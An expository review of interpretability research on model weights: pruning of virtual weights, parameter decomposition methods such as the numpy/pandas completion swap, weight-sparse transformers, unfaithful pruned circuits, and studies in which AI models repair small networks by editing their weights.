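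Attention carries the activating signal from tokens such as "public" and ");", which indicate that the text is code. Newlines and other white space receive similar amounts of this signal. The negative direct weights keep the feature inactive on the other white space. Suppose the feature activates when its input exceeds 3, and attention supplies 5 at both kinds of token. A direct weight of 0.2 raises the input at a newline to 5.2, so the feature activates. A direct weight of −4 lowers the input at another white-space token to 1, so the feature stays inactive.

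The researchers arrived at this explanation after sorting weights by effectiveness or helpfulness, which brought up the weights for newlines and white space. Sorting works here because they calculate effectiveness for features by removing a weight and checking whether the feature switches on or off. A simpler estimate that ignores inactive features would assign the weight of −4 zero effectiveness, even though removing it would switch the feature on.

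The explanation fits the measured inputs, but a further intervention could test it more directly. If the negative weights keep the feature inactive on white space, replacing them with the newline's weight should activate the feature there in code and have much less effect in ordinary prose.

### Removing most of the connections

To see how these patterns hold across the whole model, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to include many from the top of the effectiveness ranking. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the ranking, but all the weights at the top were helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

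They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly.

| Weights kept | Approximate number | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

Removing 70% of the weights lowered the probability of the right token by only about 1% of its value on average. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every stage. However, keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, greatly reduced performance.

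A model with 50 million connections is still far too large to read. A better way of choosing weights might not help much, because many of them seem to be useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, though about half would if their effects were random. But even when the researchers counted only weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero, tens of percent of the sample remained. That would leave tens of millions of connections to interpret in a one-layer model.

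The useful effects are much more concentrated than one would expect from the counts. The positive values in the sample total about 13 times as much as the negative ones, and 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the positive total. In the full model, that would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters. Keeping 99% of the positive total would take 13.6% of the weights, or about 45 million. The 90% estimate depends on fewer than 200 sampled weights, so it could change if the sample missed a few very helpful ones.

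### Removing a weight that the original model doesn't have

Setting a virtual weight to zero intervenes on the expanded model, and no edit to the original matrices has the same effect. For example, in the network that copies three features through two dimensions, someone could change the virtual weight from the second feature to the first from −0.5 to 0 and leave the other eight alone. No network with two dimensions can have the resulting nine weights, even if it writes and reads along different directions. Similarly, changing the vector for "IN" to remove its connection to "utions" would also change its connections to other tokens.

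The expanded model gives the same predictions as the original, so its weights describe paths that contribute to those predictions. But correcting a harmful virtual weight in the original model might require losing something useful that shares the same dimensions.

Scores for single weights also don't account for interactions between weights. Suppose one path adds 3 to a feature's input and another subtracts 3, much like the two position paths in the newline example. Removing either path alone changes the input by 3, so both look important, but removing both leaves the input unchanged. Two useful weights can also look unimportant when removed one at a time if either can compensate for the loss of the other, as with the interchangeable matrices in a larger network.

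In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a ranking of parts to avoid testing every possible group. They intervene on many parts at once and vary the number they leave alone from one training step to the next. The pruning experiment partly addresses the same problem, because it removes millions of weights together. It shows that the least effective 70% do little even as a group, but it doesn't show that the ranking finds the smallest sufficient set of weights.

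The transcoder is another source of error. Turner and colleagues admit several of its features respond to more than one thing, and they suspect the attention heads do too. A connection that looks like interference might therefore be useful for a second meaning that nobody has noticed. The model was also still improving when training stopped. In the 2025 toy model, longer training gave the interference weights a more regular structure, so the proportions of useful and harmful weights could differ in a model trained for longer.

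### Using connections to choose between features

Estimating effectiveness for every connection isn't practical in a frontier model. A method that needs less compute multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly its two features are active together in real text. This removes connections between features that never occur together. Researchers had found many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

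Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a test of whether this information predicts the results of interventions. In one example, a language model has to give the colour of grass in one word. Two active features both respond to the word "green" and raise the logits of related tokens. Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

Their connections explain the difference. The first feature leads to others about naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second leads to features about the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. The researchers therefore predicted that the second feature would matter for a different question, which asked for the code for green. Suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

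They repeated the comparison with ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means that the right feature always comes first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
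|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the output tokens it favours | 0.446 |
| The text, plus the features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Connections helped more than output tokens did, but the best score is closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. With only ten groups, some of the improvement may be due to chance.

### A different choice of units

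The large number of useful connections in the one-layer model may result from describing the model in terms of tokens and transcoder features. If each of 100 tokens that end a word makes each of 100 tokens that begin a word more likely, describing this token by token takes 10,000 connections. With one unit that stands for "a word has just ended", it takes 100 connections into the unit and 100 out of it. Turner and colleagues think finding better units is more promising than finding a better score for the existing weights.

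Some researchers learn the units from the weights themselves, as Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) do in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Others train models with few connections from the start, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Learned pieces of a weight matrix might still be subject to interference, because they communicate through the residual stream. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody has tested whether one early method of this kind separates useful connections from interference in a network where the interference is known.

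Olah and colleagues also question whether a network's weights are always a sum of pieces that do separate jobs. Suppose two features share one dimension, one using positive numbers and the other negative, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 does this, but adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4, which is wrong for both. One could treat the shared weight as one piece that doubles everything, but Olah and colleagues say this becomes less natural when the features' directions overlap only partly.

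## Splitting matrices into parts and training models with few weights

One way to explain an existing model is to learn new units from its weights. A model trained to have few nonzero weights is easier to explain, but it may work differently from the models people already use, so explaining it may reveal little about them.

### Two ways to split one matrix

Parameter decomposition expresses a weight matrix as a sum of components. The simplest kind of component is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ, which multiplies u by the dot product of v and the input.

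Suppose a matrix W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so it turns (a, b) into (2a + b, a + b). We can split W by columns into A, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and B, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). We can also split it by rows into C, with rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), and D, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). All four parts have rank one, and A + B and C + D both equal W.

| Input | Output of W | A + B | C + D |
|---|---|---|---|
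| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) + (0, 0) | (2, 0) + (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) + (1, 1) | (1, 0) + (0, 1) |

If a and b are never active together, each input needs only one of A and B but both C and D. Parameter decomposition would choose A and B, because it looks for a set of components where each input needs only a few.

The choice depends on the inputs as well as the matrix. If a always equalled b, a single component with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1, 1) would always give the right output. The rest of W, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0), would have no effect. The components therefore describe how a network uses a matrix on certain data, and other data could lead to a different split.

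### Removing components at random

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component is a full set of weights for the network, and the components have to add up to the original weights. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, keeps the k highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It also penalises high-rank components.

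Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, list the drawbacks. Every component takes up as much memory as the network itself, someone has to choose k in advance, and gradients are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed. Their own method uses rank-one components and tests them by removing them. For each input, a small auxiliary network gives every component an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the component by

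m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 keeps its full strength, and one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between full strength and nothing. Training requires the output to stay the same under these random reductions, and it penalises high values of g. A component can therefore keep a high g only if the output suffers without it. In the example, halving B doesn't change the output for (1, 0), but halving A changes it from (2, 1) to (1, 0.5). On this input, A should get a g near 1 and B a g near 0.

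Random reductions also detect components that only cancel each other. Suppose the decomposition of W had two more components, E with rows (0, 0) and (0, 5), and its opposite, −E. The total would still be W. On the input (0, 1), removing both leaves the output at (1, 1), so a test that removed every supposedly unneeded component at once would miss them. But removing E alone changes the output to (1, −4).

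Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models this way. In a larger network, random reductions can miss a problem because many small errors mostly cancel. Suppose a network has 100 supposedly unneeded components. Half add 0.1 to a logit and half subtract 0.1. Reducing each by a random amount typically changes the logit by about 0.3, but removing only those that add to it lowers the logit by 5.

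Braun and colleagues therefore search for the reductions that do the most damage and train the components to withstand them. They applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is small but was trained on ordinary text. Many of the components in its attention layers span several heads, so studying one head at a time would show only part of each such component. As a proof of concept, they used their understanding of the components to change part of how the model predicts emotions.

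Passing this test doesn't make a decomposition unique. When Braun and colleagues decomposed the same model twice from different random starting points, the best-matching components had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5 in both their input and output directions. Some disagreement is harmless, since a rank-two mechanism can be written as a sum of two rank-one components in infinitely many ways. But this means a single component may be only an arbitrary part of a mechanism. They add in a footnote that this assumes networks other than toy models have "ground truth" mechanisms at all.

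### Swapping "np" and "pd"

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only what a model uses on chosen inputs. A large remainder component in each matrix covers everything else. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can remove the remainder, so the small components have to produce the right output without it. On ordinary text, the remainder stays in place, and training penalises the small components for being needed.

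They tried this on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the usual abbreviations for these Python libraries. They found 248 components, some of which mattered for only one of the two prompts. Removing the components specific to one prompt suppressed its completion, while the model's predictions on other text stayed almost the same, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.01.

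A control decomposition used only the two prompts, with no ordinary text and no remainder. Its components also reproduced the completions, but removing them badly damaged the model's predictions on other text. Two prompts don't determine what a component should do on other inputs, so a decomposition can reproduce the target completions perfectly and still be useless for editing.

They then tried to swap the two completions. Each component reads one direction and writes another, so they kept the input directions and swapped the output directions between a numpy component and a pandas component. They also rescaled the outputs, because the two components were active to different degrees. They edited one pair of components in an attention value matrix and one pair in an MLP output matrix in the same layer.

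The model now completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in ordinary code. On most other tokens the divergence stayed below 0.1, even where the model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. This is better evidence than the erasure, because the components predicted a specific wrong answer and hadn't been trained for swaps. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs, so they didn't pick the best result out of many.

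It is stronger evidence about storage than a rank-one edit like Meng and colleagues', which writes a new answer wherever the researcher chooses. Here the directions come from the trained weights, and removing the components destroys the association. But the task is easy, because each prompt is a short, fixed sequence that the model has memorised.

The same method can isolate a broader skill. Vigouroux and Sharkey took a four-layer model and extracted 1,638 components that handle CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. A model made only of these components stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but its predictions for every other language collapsed.

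One remaining problem is that the components depend on the chosen inputs, as in the two-by-two example. For the numpy and pandas prompts, the targeted method found 77 components in the four-layer model, whereas the full decomposition of that model uses at least 1,708 on the same prompts. The targeted method can merge components that always act together on the chosen inputs.

The other problem is that training rewards using few components, so it may leave a backup mechanism in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with two attention layers that could each do the task alone, and the decomposition missed many of the components involved. They found preliminary signs of the same failure in the CSS experiment, though not for numpy and pandas. Someone trying to erase dangerous knowledge from a model could therefore remove every component the method found and still leave a working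 copy of that knowledge.

### A query and a key in the name-completion circuit

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposes all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 components. Each component is tied to one feature of the model's activations and is active only when that feature is. Training requires the active components to reproduce each matrix's own output, whereas earlier methods mostly judged components by the model's final output.

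They used the components to study the circuit that completes a sentence with the right name. Head 8.6 is one of the heads that steer later heads away from the repeated name. They found a component in its query matrix that contributes strongly to the head's attention pattern, along with a partner component in its key matrix. Subtracting both from the weights greatly weakened the head's attention at the position where it normally picks up the repeated name.

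This supports the claim that the pair helps direct the head's attention. The main text doesn't report whether the model then chose the wrong name more often, what else the edit changed, or what removing a random pair would have done. The circuit has other heads in the same group, so the model could still choose the right name even if this head stopped working.

Cao and colleagues did use random controls in a separate experiment, on one matrix in each of three models. They removed the components that most affected a chosen feature, then divided the change in that feature by the change in other features. The table compares this score with the score for removing the same number of random components.

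| Matrix | Their method | Method of Braun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, MLP input, layer 0 | 3.1 times random | 0.9 times |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP output, layer 13 | 2.7 times | 0.5 times |
| Qwen-3 8B, attention output, layer 17 | 6.7 times | 0.9 times |

The edits are much better targeted than random ones, and Qwen-3 8B is over a hundred times the size of the model that Braun and colleagues decomposed. But the edits' highest score in the table's experiments was only 0.053 before the comparison with random edits, so by this measure the other features still changed far more than the target did.

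The method also drops the requirement that its components add up to the original matrix, and training no longer checks that unneeded components can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested objectives of this kind and found mixed or harmful effects. Without these objectives, the components describe how to reproduce a matrix's output on typical activations. This is a weaker claim about an existing model than saying the matrix consists of these components.

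### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues avoid having to divide up a matrix. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. In the model discussed below, which they trained on Python code, about 99% of the weights are zero.

To find the circuit for a task, they then prune the model, searching for a small set of internal units that can still do the task when every other unit is fixed at its average value.

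One such circuit predicts the quotation mark that closes a Python string, which must match the one that opened it. An early neuron responds to both single and double quotation marks, and another distinguishes between them. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

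Gao and colleagues found that the circuit still closes strings when they remove the rest of the model, so it is sufficient for the task. When they instead remove the circuit's few connections from the full model, the model fails at the task, so those connections are necessary. Both results concern a model trained to have simple circuits. An ordinary model might close strings in a similar way, but that would need a separate test.

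### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tried to describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model normally sees.

Researchers set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write short rules describing those places. For one weight, the best rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". To test a rule, they set the weight to zero only where the rule didn't apply, then only where it did.

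recovery = 1 − (extra loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies) / (extra loss with the weight removed everywhere)

The inverse score uses the same formula but keeps the weight only where the rule doesn't apply. To pass, a rule must have a recovery of at least 0.75, have an inverse score of at most 0.25, and apply to no more than half of all tokens. The last condition is needed because a rule that applied everywhere would recover everything.

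Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping the weight only where the rule applies leaves 0.0001 of that increase, the recovery score is 0.9. If keeping it everywhere else instead leaves 0.0008, the inverse score is 0.2. The rule passes with these two scores. For the "import" weight, the recovery score was 100% and the inverse score was 0%.

The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. For the last column, the rule also had to score reliably well across ten new samples of text.

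| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison, because they have the same design and training text. A weight in the sparse model was about six times as likely to pass the strictest test. Testing rules on the same text they were fitted to would have made the difference look much smaller, because a rule can fit chance patterns in one sample.

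Weights in sparse models also tend to have larger effects, which are easier to measure. The larger effects can't explain the whole difference, since the sparse models did better even among weights with effects of similar size. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the zero weights are trivial to explain, so most of the numbers in a sparse model have an explanation. But only the nonzero weights contribute to the model's computation, and at least 85% of them failed. Some of those may have a role that the rules can't express, because the rules use only nearby tokens and can't easily describe a condition such as being inside an open string.

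A rule that passes predicts when a weight matters but not what the weight does in those cases. In the Python model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights distinguish numbers of one, two and three digits, among other things. They describe the neuron more precisely than the label "number neuron" but don't explain how the model uses the length of a number.

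### A readable circuit can be the wrong one

The story models came from work by Drori, who warns in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) that a small, readable circuit can misrepresent the model it came from. Pruning selects for circuits that are small and get the answers right, but this doesn't guarantee that the full model gets its answers in the same way.

Suppose a network has to output its input x. It adds x to the output directly. It also makes a copy, s, which one connection adds to the output and another subtracts. The output is therefore x + s − s, so the copy has no effect on it. Pruning could remove the direct route and the subtraction, leaving a simple circuit that outputs s, which is always correct because s equals x.

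It would also pass both tests used on the string circuit. It is sufficient because it does the task alone. Removing its connection from s to the output leaves the full network with x − s, which is always 0, so the connection looks necessary too.

An intervention on s exposes the mistake. If the input is 5 and a researcher sets s to 7, the circuit outputs 7, but the full network still outputs 5. A pruned circuit therefore needs the kind of test that Geiger and colleagues apply to algorithms. Models trained to be sparse still need this test, though it is easier to do on them because there are fewer values to change.

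### Claude writes the weights

If someone understands a network's weights, they should be able to repair the network by changing them. Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked it to identify, repair or write them, which they called weight-space programming. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks, and set the grading rules for each experiment in advance.

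Claude was good at finding structure. In three small language models without their embeddings, it identified the main copying head in all 15 attempts. It was much worse at inferring what data a network had been trained on. It said all three models had been trained on English, but one had been trained on Python and another on Japanese written in Roman letters.

| Task | Before | After Claude's edit |
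|---|---|---|
| Make a car swing back and forth to climb a hill | 0% success | 99.9–100% in five attempts |
| Make a hovering spacecraft land between two flags | 0% success | 67.7–85.6% in five attempts |
| Stop Qwen3.5-0.8B repeating itself on mathematics problems | 6.7% correct | 51.4–58.1% in three runs |

For the car and the spacecraft, Claude had to answer in a single reply and couldn't test its edits. Its diagnoses were correct but incomplete. It noticed, for instance, that the first network always pushes the car to the right. But its edits wrote a known control rule, such as always pushing the car in the direction it is already moving, into a few neurons instead of repairing what the networks had learned. Nine of the ten edits switched off the trained neurons, and the tenth overrode them. These edits work because Claude knew how to solve the task, so they are little evidence that it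 understood the original mechanism.

Claude also wrote a network for playing Go on a small board, starting from zeros and without running it. The network won 85% to 94% of its games against each of three opponents, although a simple rule-based program could win about half of its games against them. People can explain Claude's network because Claude wrote down the steps it carries out. The opponents learned their weights in training, and beating them does not explain how they play.

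### The same fault, repaired in different places

The clearest comparison is on the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B, which both studies used. It often repeats itself until it runs out of space, especially with sentences that begin with "Wait". When it finished a problem on the MATH-500 benchmark, its answer was always right. The edits therefore worked by stopping the repetition and didn't have to improve the model's mathematics.

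Astra traced the repetition to a direction written by two MLP layers in the middle of the network, and subtracted that direction from those layers' output matrices. Claude worked at the end of the network, where it reduced the scale of all the logits, lowered the scores for "Wait" and raised the score for the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Both could test their edits on a limited number of practice problems, and Claude also received averages of the model's activations.

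| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | Score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, in Kundu's tests | 0 | 6.7% |
| Only the scaling from Claude's edit | 1,024 | 20.9% |
| Claude's full edit | 6,144 | 58.1% |
| Astra's edit, in the original study | 131,072 | 48.1%, up from 7.9% |

The second row is an important control that shrinks all the logits. This has nearly the same effect as raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Shrinking the logits accounts for a little over a quarter of the gain in the table and almost all of the gain on a separate test of following instructions. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, Claude found no edit that helped, and neither had Astra.

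Edits this different can repair the same fault. For example, suppose the model chooses between "Wait", with a logit of 3, and stopping, with a logit of 2.

| Edit | Logits for "Wait" and stopping | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 2 | 27% |
| Multiply both logits by 0.6 | 1.8 and 1.2 | 35% |
| Multiply only the logit for "Wait" by 0.7 | 2.1 and 2 | 48% |
| Remove an earlier signal that adds 1 to "Wait" | 2 and 2 | 50% |

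All three edits make stopping more likely, but only the last removes a cause inside the network. A reader couldn't tell from the improvement alone which edit had been made. As in Hase and colleagues' fact-editing experiments, a successful repair doesn't show that the edited weights caused the fault, or that editing other weights couldn't have fixed it.

The two repairs could still be parts of one explanation, in which a signal in the middle layers eventually raises the score of "Wait". Kundu found some evidence against this. The average difference between the activations of repeating and finished answers was almost at right angles to the directions that Claude edited. But averages can hide a signal that appears only at certain tokens, and he didn't test Astra's direction.

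Testing both interventions on loops that never use the word "Wait" could distinguish between the explanations. If the direction in the middle layers causes repetition in general, removing it should stop these loops too. Lowering the score of "Wait" should leave most of them unchanged.
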